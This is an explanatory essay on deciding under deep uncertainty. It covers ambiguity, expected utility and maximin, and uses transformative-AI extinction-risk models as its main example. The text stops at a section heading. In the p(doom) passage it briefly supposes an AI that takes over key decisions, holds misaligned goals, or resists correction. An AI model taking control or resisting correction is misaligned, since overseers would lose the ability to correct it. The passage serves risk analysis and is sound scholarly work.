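# Decision-making under deep uncertainty when both downside and upside outcomes matter

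## Deep uncertainty, and why gains count as well as losses

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the problem of choosing well when the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how their actions lead to outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or what the outcomes are worth. Engineers face this problem when they size a reservoir for the climate of 2090, and governments face it when they decide how fast to let a powerful new technology spread. Such choices can turn out terribly, but many can also turn out far better than anyone planned for. Judging options only by their possible losses will often lead to a different choice than judging them by both losses and gains.

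### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

The usual starting point is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the economist Frank Knight based a theory of business profit on the distinction between uncertainty that people can measure and uncertainty that they cannot. He called the measurable kind "risk", where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as an insurer does. He kept the word "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases to count.

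Knight's terms departed from ordinary usage, in which people spoke, and still speak, of the "risk" of a loss and the "uncertainty" of a gain. He thought this ambiguity was fatal and removed it. In his sense, an unmeasurable chance of a windfall is as much an uncertainty as an unmeasurable chance of ruin.

Knight also conceded more to probability than his reputation suggests. Someone who faces a single case, he wrote, turns his opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and feels towards it as he would towards any other probability, so the difference doesn't affect how he acts. A sensible person also rarely treats one case as isolated, since good luck in one venture tends to make up for bad luck in another. Knight made an exception for decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or his life, where a loss would leave no further cases to average over.

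Many economists doubted that Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty mattered. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage made this doubt precise by proposing to infer people's beliefs from their bets. If 2 to 1 are the lowest odds at which a person will bet on an event, that person gives it a probability of 1/3, whether or not any statistics exist. If all of a person's bets follow a few rules of consistency, they imply a numerical probability for everything the person is willing to bet on, which leaves less room, and perhaps none, for uncertainty that can't be measured.

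The best-known reply is a thought experiment in Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed ratio, and a second holds exactly 50 of each. A bettor wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of the ball drawn. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But a majority would rather bet on red from the second urn than on red from the first, and they also prefer the second urn when betting on black.

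No single probability is consistent with both answers. Let *p* be the bettor's probability of drawing red from the first urn. Preferring the second urn for red implies *p* < 1/2, while preferring it for black implies 1 − *p* < 1/2, so *p* > 1/2. Either these bettors are making a mistake and need more practice with the axioms, or they are responding to something that a single number does not capture. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa leaned toward the first explanation. Ellsberg admitted that he had collected his answers under thoroughly unscientific conditions, but he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supported the pattern.

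Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. One common way to represent it is to use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For the first urn, the set has 101 members, one for each possible number of red balls from 0 to 100. The set doesn't favour bad outcomes over good ones. The first urn may hold 100 balls of the colour the bettor named, and a small minority of Ellsberg's respondents preferred that urn whichever colour they were betting on.

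### Deep uncertainty and its levels

Ellsberg's bettor is ignorant of one thing only. He knows how drawing a ball works, what can come out, and what $100 is worth to him. Long-range policy offers no such comfort. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, gave the definition that most of the later literature repeats. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things:

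1. the models that relate the main driving forces to one another;
2. the probability distributions over the key variables;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Ambiguity is the second item by itself.

The words "or cannot agree" mean that uncertainty can be deep even when each party is quite sure of its own model, if the parties have to decide together. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* lists such differences of perspective as a separate source of deep uncertainty, alongside the limits on predicting complex systems and the fact that those systems keep changing while people study them. More data may help with some of this, but it will do little to resolve disagreement over what outcomes are worth.

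Analysts in this field often arrange states of knowledge on a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. At Level 1, people admit they are not quite certain but see no need to measure their doubt, as with the time the rubbish is collected. At Level 2, they can attach probabilities to outcomes, and the stock example is choosing a supermarket queue. At Level 3, they can list a few plausible futures without giving them probabilities, and they look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them, such as leaving an umbrella in the car. Some versions of the scale let people rank the futures by likelihood at this level. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where people either can bound the future with many plausible possibilities but cannot rank them, or know only that they do not know. Some authors treat the second of these conditions as a separate Level 5.

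Misjudging the level of uncertainty is expensive. Most traffic forecasts for the Channel Tunnel did not account for low-cost airlines or changes in ferry prices, and passenger numbers were still below the predictions twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994. False confidence can also lead to missed gains. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the field, lists missed opportunities alongside overconfidence and policies that fail at the first surprise.

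Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has become a standard example because no part of the three-part definition is settled for it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe both potentially severe harms and significant benefits in healthcare, research and education, and consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 stalls, keeps its present pace or accelerates dramatically. There is no earlier case to learn from. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its forecasters, and that people with the same data and similar training still disagree. *Understanding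 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to stop work that advances towards artificial superintelligence. If states are wrong to continue, the result is human extinction, whereas if they are wrong to halt, they forgo economic, scientific and medical benefits and could fall behind states that never signed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the suitability of deep-uncertainty methods for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, "largely untested".

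### A small decision table

Rules for choosing under deep uncertainty look very different but need much the same inputs. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reduces these to three: a list of options, a list of scenarios, and a measure of how each option performs in each scenario. An option is something the decision-maker can do. A scenario is one plausible state of the world, which may or may not be assigned a probability.

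Suppose a society has to decide what to do about a powerful new technology. It can leave the technology alone (Hold), adopt it in stages (Gradual) or adopt it all at once (Fast). The four scenarios are ordered from worst to best. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is, on a scale where 40 is twice as far above zero as 20. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates about AI or any other real technology.

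| Option | Worst | Poor | Good | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | −20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Fast | −100 | −10 | 40 | 150 |

(Lempert and colleagues use "scenario" for a state of the world together with a chosen strategy. In their vocabulary the table contains twelve scenarios, one per cell, where the usage here counts four.)

No option is best in every scenario. In the Worst scenario, Hold is best with a score of 0, compared with −20 for Gradual and −100 for Fast. In the Poor scenario, Hold and Gradual tie, and Fast does slightly worse. Fast is best in the Good and Best scenarios, by a wide margin in the latter. Gradual is never the sole best option, but it can't be ruled out, because it does better than Fast in the two bad scenarios and better than Hold in the two good ones. If one option were at least as good as the others in all four scenarios, the society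 could choose it without considering probabilities or caution. Since none is, the society needs a way to weigh a loss in one scenario against a gain in another.

The table also simplifies real life by assuming that everyone accepts the same four scenarios and twelve numbers. Only the probabilities are unknown, which puts the example nearer to Level 3 than to Level 4. The rules still lead to different choices.

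The Hold row is the baseline, showing what happens if nobody takes the risky option. Setting it to 0 is a convention, since adding 50 to every cell of the table would leave the gaps between options unchanged. But using the same value in all four scenarios assumes that a society that holds back is equally well off whatever the world turns out to be like. This is the most questionable assumption in the example, and it is often false. A country that declines a new vaccine still has the disease, so its baseline depends on how the epidemic goes.

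A reference point is a level on the scale of outcomes, whereas a baseline is a course of events. Results above the reference point count as upside and results below it as downside. It can be the status quo, a target, or the average result of the option being assessed, and the choice affects how options are rated. The 20 that Gradual earns in the Good scenario is upside when measured from 0, but it is a shortfall of 10 if the society has set a target of at least 30. A rule that penalises shortfalls would then rate Gradual lower.

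### How bad an outcome is, and how much it counts

Suppose two members of this society both vote against Fast. The first thinks a collapse would be ten times worse than −100. The second accepts −100 as a fair measure of the harm but thinks it wrong to treat that harm as cancelled by an equally likely gain of the same size. They could easily think they are making the same point, but the first is arguing about utility, and would change her vote if someone convinced her that the collapse would be milder. Evidence about the collapse has no bearing on the second member's reason, because he is arguing about risk attitude, which here means the extra weight that a decision rule gives to bad outcomes.

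Someone may turn down a gamble because extra money is less useful to them or because they give bad outcomes more weight. Ann and Bob are each offered either 100 for certain or a fair coin toss for 200 or nothing. For Ann, the first hundred is worth 10 units of utility and the second only 4, so the toss has an expected utility of 7. She takes the sure money, worth 10, without giving the bad outcome any special weight. For Bob, each hundred is worth 10 units, so the toss and the sure money have the same expected utility. He still takes the sure money, because he gives losing the toss a weight of 0.6 and winning it 0.4, which lowers the toss's value to 8. Both are risk averse in the ordinary sense of preferring a sure result to a gamble with the same expected amount, and an observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell which reason each of them had.

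Confusing how bad an outcome is with how cautious to be about risking it invites double counting. An analyst who is afraid of risking a catastrophe may enter its utility as −1000 for that reason, then apply a rule that gives extra weight to the worst case, which counts the same fear twice. The numbers in the table are utilities, so they already fully reflect how bad each outcome is, and any further caution has to come from the rule. Whether further caution is ever justified is one of the main disputes between the schools.

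Beliefs about the future are also separate from attitudes to risk. Knight distinguished a person's confidence in a judgment from their willingness to take chances on it. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may choose differently. A government official might give more weight to security, for example, and a venture capitalist to innovation. An analyst who chooses a decision rule on technical grounds is still choosing an attitude to risk, because, as McPhail and colleagues show, the scenarios a rule takes into account give it a degree of risk aversion. Choosing a rule that uses only the Worst column therefore fixes that attitude before anyone has discussed it.

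### The positions

Approaches to deep uncertainty differ mostly over whether caution is safe and whether the probabilities can be trusted. Expected utility maximisers assign a probability to every scenario, however rough, and choose the option with the highest weighted average. Worst-case rules ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Critics of these rules object that uncertainty can also bring good surprises, and that guarding only against bad ones means missing gains. Info-gap theory, which also does without probabilities, scores an option on both how much unfavourable error it can tolerate and how little favourable surprise it needs to produce a windfall. Robust decision-making looks for an option that performs acceptably, or leaves little regret, across many scenarios, rather than for the best option. Semi-deviation methods keep the average but subtract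 a penalty only for shortfalls, so a large upside doesn't count against an option. Another group of measures compares gains with losses but weights them differently. Risk-weighted expected utility keeps the probabilities but can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

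## Maximising expected utility: the argument and the models of transformative AI

Expected utility theory treats deep uncertainty like a game of dice, by comparing the average utility of each option. If the four scenarios in the table are equally likely, Hold averages 0, Gradual 15 and Fast 20, so the society adopts the technology at once. Fast's possible loss of 100 and possible gain of 150 both count in full.

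### Why gains and losses share one scale

The familiar defence of averages is that they work out well over many repetitions. That doesn't help much with a technology that a society can adopt only once, and Knight had already made an exception for gambles that stake everything. A better defence makes no appeal to repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that people act as if they were maximising the expectation of some utility function whenever their preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

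1. Completeness: they can compare any two gambles, even if only to find them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
3. Continuity: if they rank B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
4. Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble that may yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that may yield B.

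Continuity puts gains and losses on one scale by comparing the status quo with gambles between the best result in the table, 150, and the worst, −100. If the society would need at least a 40% chance of the best result to give up the status quo, the status quo has a value of 0, because 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 100 = 0. On this reading, the numbers represent the gambles the society would accept. Its members contradict themselves if they agree to the numbers but would keep the status quo rather than accept a 50% chance of the best result and a 50% chance of the worst.

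Critics reject independence more often than any other condition. Leonard Savage used a version of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where probabilities are not given in advance. He argued that a scenario in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. Hold and Gradual both yield 0 in the Poor scenario. Suppose the society would pick Gradual if it knew that the Poor scenario was false. If that scenario is true, the choice makes no difference, so the society may as well pick Gradual without finding out. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from conditions like this one, so his followers think that thin evidence does not justify refusing to name a probability. Ellsberg's bettors violate his conditions, and so does anyone who follows risk-weighted utility, a rival theory that deliberately gives up independence.

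Cautious people can meet all four conditions, because the curve of the utility function can represent their caution. Suppose the numbers in the table were amounts of wealth, and the utility of an amount *x* were −exp(−*x*/50). Starting from 0, a gain of 50 then adds 0.63 to utility and a loss of 50 removes 1.72, so the loss counts nearly three times as much. The certainty equivalent of an option is the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. It is 0 for Hold, about 7 for Gradual and about −41 for Fast, so Gradual is now the best option. This curve also has a ceiling. No gain, however large, can add more than 1 to utility, while a loss of 35 removes 1, so a person with this curve would refuse an even bet between losing 35 and winning any amount. Several of the conclusions about AI depend on whether such a ceiling exists.

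People can also use the theory without agreeing on a probability. If the table's entries are again read as utilities, the Worst scenario has probability *p*, and the other three scenarios are equally likely, then Fast has the highest expected utility when *p* is below 29%, Gradual when it is between 29% and 57%, and Hold when it is above 57%. Someone who puts the Worst scenario at 2% and someone who puts it at 25% should therefore both choose Fast, despite their large disagreement about the risk.

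### Growth against extinction

Economists who model transformative AI mostly look for a break-even point of this kind. Let *U*₀ be expected welfare without the technology and *U*₁ expected welfare if the technology arrives and goes well, and give extinction a value of zero. Going ahead with an extinction risk of δ is worthwhile if (1 − δ)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so

break-even risk = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

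A risk of up to 50% is acceptable if success would double the value of the future, but the limit falls to just under 5% if success would improve the future by only 5%. The models below all use this formula, and their results differ because they use different values for *U*₀ and *U*₁.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) measures the benefit of AI mainly as economic growth. In his simpler model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. The society should stop using AI once another year of growth no longer makes up for the added risk. This happens when the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Because this is below 10, continued use is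 worthwhile in the model, and how long it remains so depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Economists describe this loss of value with a curvature parameter, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling. With curvature 1, the society in Jones's model should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With curvature 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the target ratio falls to 5, which is below today's 6, and the society should never start. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as completely made up, so anyone's range of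 uncertainty easily includes both running the AI for 40 years and never running it.

His second model has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% or becomes unlimited at once, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the mortality |
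|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At curvature 2 or 3, utility has an upper bound, and people who already live well are not far from it, so even unlimited consumption hardly raises the highest acceptable risk of extinction. At curvature 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer the higher curvatures. His preference seems sensible, because a utility function that accepts a 99% chance of killing everyone in return for an infinite reward is probably mistaken.

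### Longer lives

Halving mortality changes the answer much more than unlimited wealth does, unless curvature is close to 1. Extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling on utility from consumption, and they are in the same units as the loss from extinction. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year net of births, and mortality acts as a further discount, which falls from 1% to 0.5% with AI. A constant stream of well-being is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 years without AI and 1/0.015 = 67 years with it. This gives a break-even extinction risk of 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%, even if consumption doesn't rise.

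A lower discount rate therefore reduces the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, because the future that could be lost counts for more, but raises it if AI also halves mortality. When Jones reduces his net discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (births can push it below zero), the highest acceptable risk at curvature 2 with unlimited consumption falls from 7% to 3% with wealth alone, and rises from 30% to 91% when mortality is also halved.

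Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes longer lives as far as they will go. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about extinction risks, and by superintelligence he means AI well beyond human ability. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

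(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The formula is the same as before, with 40 for *U*₀ and 1,400 for *U*₁. If life after the launch is also better, the limit rises a little further. If medicine adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom concludes that launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so the status quo isn't safe for the people living in it. It may still be fairly safe for humanity as a species, and most objections to his paper start from this difference between the risk to individuals and the risk to the species.

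### Why similar formulas give 97% and 0.001%

At the other extreme are Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They break the probability of catastrophe into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over the important decisions, its goals are misaligned with human welfare, or they are aligned at first but the AI later resists correction. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of these steps, then

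*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Someone who knows nothing and puts each at 50% arrives at 19%. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect from well-known researchers run from 0% to almost 100%, so they calculate the highest tolerable risk instead of predicting the actual one. In their model, a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The model has no equivalent of Gradual, so the only options are ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and a gamble on growth of about 30% a year.

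With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, they find that a planner with curvature 1 should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. At curvature 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (The paper's text prints 0.0028%, but its table and equations give 0.28%.) At curvature 2, the limit is about 0.001%, compared with 4.9% in Jones.

This gap arises mainly because the models value being alive differently. Different growth and discount rates account for little of it. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at any curvature, in line with what Americans give up for safety. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption at curvature 1, not far from Jones's 6,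 but about 430 at curvature 1.5 and about 47,000 at curvature 2. A person with this last valuation would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-4.7-million chance of losing that year of life, which nobody does. Using the ratio of 6 in Growiec and Prettner's equations at curvature 2 raises the break-even risk from 0.001% to about 8%.

Their most extreme figures are therefore of little use in deciding how much risk to accept, although their warning that the result is sensitive to curvature still holds. They also give a reason to be stricter about extinction than about individual deaths. Humanity can make up for individual deaths by having children, but it can't recover from everyone dying at once, so how people behave towards ordinary dangers may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept.

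Discounting explains much of the rest. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of extinction today would accept *certain* extinction in return for fast growth, provided the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future. Bostrom's 97% assumes that a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. With 3% discounting, the 40 years shrink to 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, and the break-even risk falls to 44%.

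The models use the same method and, given the same inputs, would give the same answer. A person who accepts the method still has to decide whether success brings mainly wealth or mainly longer lives, how much a year of life is worth, and how much to discount the future. Each of these decisions can change the acceptable risk more than most disputes about AI safety would. The 47,000 also comes from a modelling choice that is easy to miss.

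### When to launch

A choice between launching AI now and never launching it leaves out the option of waiting for it to become safer. Bostrom adds this option by assuming that the risk at launch falls by a constant percentage each year, while people keep dying at the ordinary rate of 2.5% a year.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year. At first, waiting gains each person about 30 life-years per year of delay, nearly all of it from the falling risk of losing a 1,400-year life. It costs about 28, because 2.5% of people die each year and lose an 80% chance of those 1,400 years. Waiting is just worthwhile, but the gain shrinks as the risk falls. The two sides balance when

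risk at launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is today's yearly mortality, *m*₁ is mortality after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. In the example the formula gives 18.6%, which the society reaches after about eight months. It should then launch, with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Starting from a risk of 80%, the best delay is about 14 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, 20 years if it falls by 2%, 14 at 10%, and under 5 at 50%. A long wait makes sense only when the risk falls fast enough to justify waiting but slowly enough that reducing it takes years. If the risk doesn't fall, the formula gives the original 97% threshold, and people should launch immediately at any risk below that.

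Bostrom then relaxes his assumptions one at a time. Discounting at 3% makes the distant centuries count for less and lengthens the eight-month wait to about 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once becomes best again in the example, because waiting now means living a worse life for longer. But however good the future is, the risk at which launching becomes best can't rise above 34% in this example, because people still want to maximise their chance of reaching that future.

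He also assumes that each extra year is worth less as lives get longer, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. A life 35 times as long is then worth only about 14 times as much. This lengthens the delays and shrinks the range of cases in which immediate launch is optimal, but not dramatically.

A more realistic version separates the time before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause once it exists. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. He assumes a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and then very little. Under most of his settings, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If the society can also control the speed of development, it should often develop the capability quickly and spend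 its time where research is most productive. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, for which he offers plausible reasons but no measurements. It also requires someone to be able to pause once the system exists.

In the last version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The initial risk may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside the progress made between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan therefore makes the launch date depend on the test results. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, this leads to a short delay on average, and a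 longer one if the system keeps failing tests. He notes that such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and that they are of little use if decision-makers ignore the results. Waiting to learn more may be valuable even if safety doesn't improve in the meantime.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Societies can also keep the upside and spend money to reduce the downside. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks what such spending is worth. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual output per person of $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20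 years, that $100,000 is 5% to 10% of output a year, if the spending could remove the whole risk.

It probably can't, so Jones derives a rule for the best level of spending:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness means the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% rise in spending. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk, and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the result is 1.8%. His full model has a more generous baseline, which assumes that half of the 1% risk can be removed, that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part, and that the danger arrives in ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he draws the inputs at random 10 million times, the best share averages 8.1%. In a third of the draws it is zero, usually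 because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Adding one the size of today's population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

The 15.8% figure in this March 2025 draft fails a simple check. Spending that share for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the utility lost from only one year of reduced consumption, which makes the spending look a tenth as expensive as it is. The 1.8% figure from the simpler rule has the same problem.

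If costs and benefits are put on the same time scale, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The 15.8% is then the best spending for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk is the best spending for a 5% risk. At a 1% risk, with his other baseline assumptions, the best amount is zero. His conclusion still holds if the risk is as high as in the survey of AI researchers he cites, where the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. It doesn't follow from the deliberately conservative risk he chose, unless future generations are given considerable weight or the spending is more effective than he assumes, and nobody has measured how effective it is.

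### Whose lives, and whose preferences

Bostrom counts only people alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, in contrast to an impersonal one that includes everyone who might ever live. His results depend mostly on this restriction. Suppose humanity's survival were worth an additional *F* life-years for every living person, and humanity would survive without superintelligence. The break-even risk would then be 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). If *F* is 1,400, so that all future generations together matter as much as the long lives of the present one, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 49%. If *F* is ten times as large, it is 9%. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from the impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

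Bostrom defends the narrower calculation as one perspective among several, leaves the impersonal analysis to future work, and writes that his results alone don't support any particular policy. A defender could add that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on people who may be born in a thousand years. But giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because readers will take away a case for rushing and Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Bostrom's motive is hard to assess, but the surgery comparison does invite readers to see a case for rushing, because a failed operation kills only one patient, who would have died anyway, and leaves everyone else alive.

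Jones acknowledges a related gap in his model. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. He grants that many people feel the two should count differently.

Extinction is also the worst outcome in these models. A future in which most people lived on in permanent servitude could be worse, in which case its utility would be negative. If such lives lasted 1,400 years and were as bad as Bostrom's good lives are good, each percentage point of that risk would lower the maximum acceptable extinction risk of 97% by two points. Expected utility theory can include such outcomes, but the modeller has to add them.

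Averages also obscure differences between people's situations. If safety improves by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with 5 years to live should launch at a 65% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk has fallen to 13%. Bostrom argues that fairness strengthens the case for speed, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that people with low consumption have more reason to gamble. The fairness argument would reverse if a life of about 70 years were already complete and further years added little, because the young would then have the most to lose from an early launch and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom rejects that view because it rests on what old age is like now, and notes that most patients over 80 in one hospital study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent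 health.

Haggstrom also objects that the calculation leaves out what people actually want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030, let alone 20% or 95%, for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom agrees that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, so he adds the curvature of 0.26. This correction is mild, since it still implies that a person with 40 years left should accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 years, which plenty of people would refuse. Someone who refused even a 1% risk would have to value 1,400 years at barely 1% more than 40, or care about something other than the length and quality of their own life.

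The second explanation is more believable. People want their children to live and the world to continue, and some don't want a world remade by machines. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live long enough to benefit while the old want their grandchildren to be safe. But the wish for humanity to continue isn't offset by a similar reason to launch early. Defenders of expected utility could add this wish to the utility function and recalculate, and the limit might then be close to what Haggstrom expects people to say. He still wouldn't be satisfied, because he also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

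## Choosing by the worst case

A break-even risk is of little use to a society that can't tell whether its own risk is 1% or 60%. Worst-case rules get around this by leaving probabilities out. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the best known of them in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Economists call it maximin, because it maximises the minimum:

choose the option *a* with the highest value of min *u*(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios *s*.

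In the running example, the worst result is 0 for Hold, −20 for Gradual and −100 for Fast, so the society chooses Hold.

An analyst without probabilities could instead treat every scenario as equally likely, which made Fast the best option in the last section, but the result depends on how she divides up the future. Suppose she splits the Worst scenario into a collapse through accident and a collapse through misuse, with the same results in both. There are now five scenarios, and collapse has a probability of 2/5 instead of 1/4. Fast's average falls from 20 to −4, and Gradual becomes the best option with an average of 8. Maximin gives the same answer however she divides the scenarios. Hubin (1980) considers contradictions of this kind a decisive reason not to assume equal probabilities, but he points out that they don't establish maximin either. There are other rules for choosing in ignorance,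 such as minimizing the largest possible regret.

A guarantee against the worst case usually means worse results in other cases. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) illustrates this with an urn that holds an unknown share of black balls. A player draws 50 balls with replacement, guesses the share, and loses the square of the error. She can guess the share she observed, or move that guess a tenth of the way towards one half. Both methods have their highest expected loss when the true share is one half. The adjusted guess reduces that loss by 19%, so maximin selects it. If every share is equally likely, however, the adjusted guess loses about 6% more on average. This is a small sacrifice compared with Hold's, which gives up a possible 150.

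### Rawls's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its most influential defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it, and he thought they would judge each arrangement by its worst position. He didn't recommend the rule for decisions in general. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the three features that Rawls thought a situation should have:

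1. The chooser has no probabilities, or none that she can trust.
2. She cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when three conditions hold to the highest degree: the chooser can't reliably estimate probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes she could hardly accept. If she chose one of those options, she would be risking a catastrophe for something she barely wants.

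In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to decide when a society should take precautions against the worst case. Sunstein repeats Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. In one, the chooser either receives $100 or is shot, and in the other, the chooser either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner thinks climate change has the same structure because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can afford the large cost of stabilising emissions.

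Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic. Otherwise anyone could demand precautions by inventing a disaster. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this condition the "anti-paranoia requirement". Sunstein finds it puzzling, because a person who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. The condition is still workable, since it is often easier to tell a negligible chance from a serious one than to tell 2% from 20%. But Gardiner's version still depends on some judgment of probability, and it gives little help when experts disagree about whether a danger is realistic.

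People can also misjudge whether the conditions hold. Gardiner applied them to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's single principle itself, arguing that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

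### Harsanyi's objection

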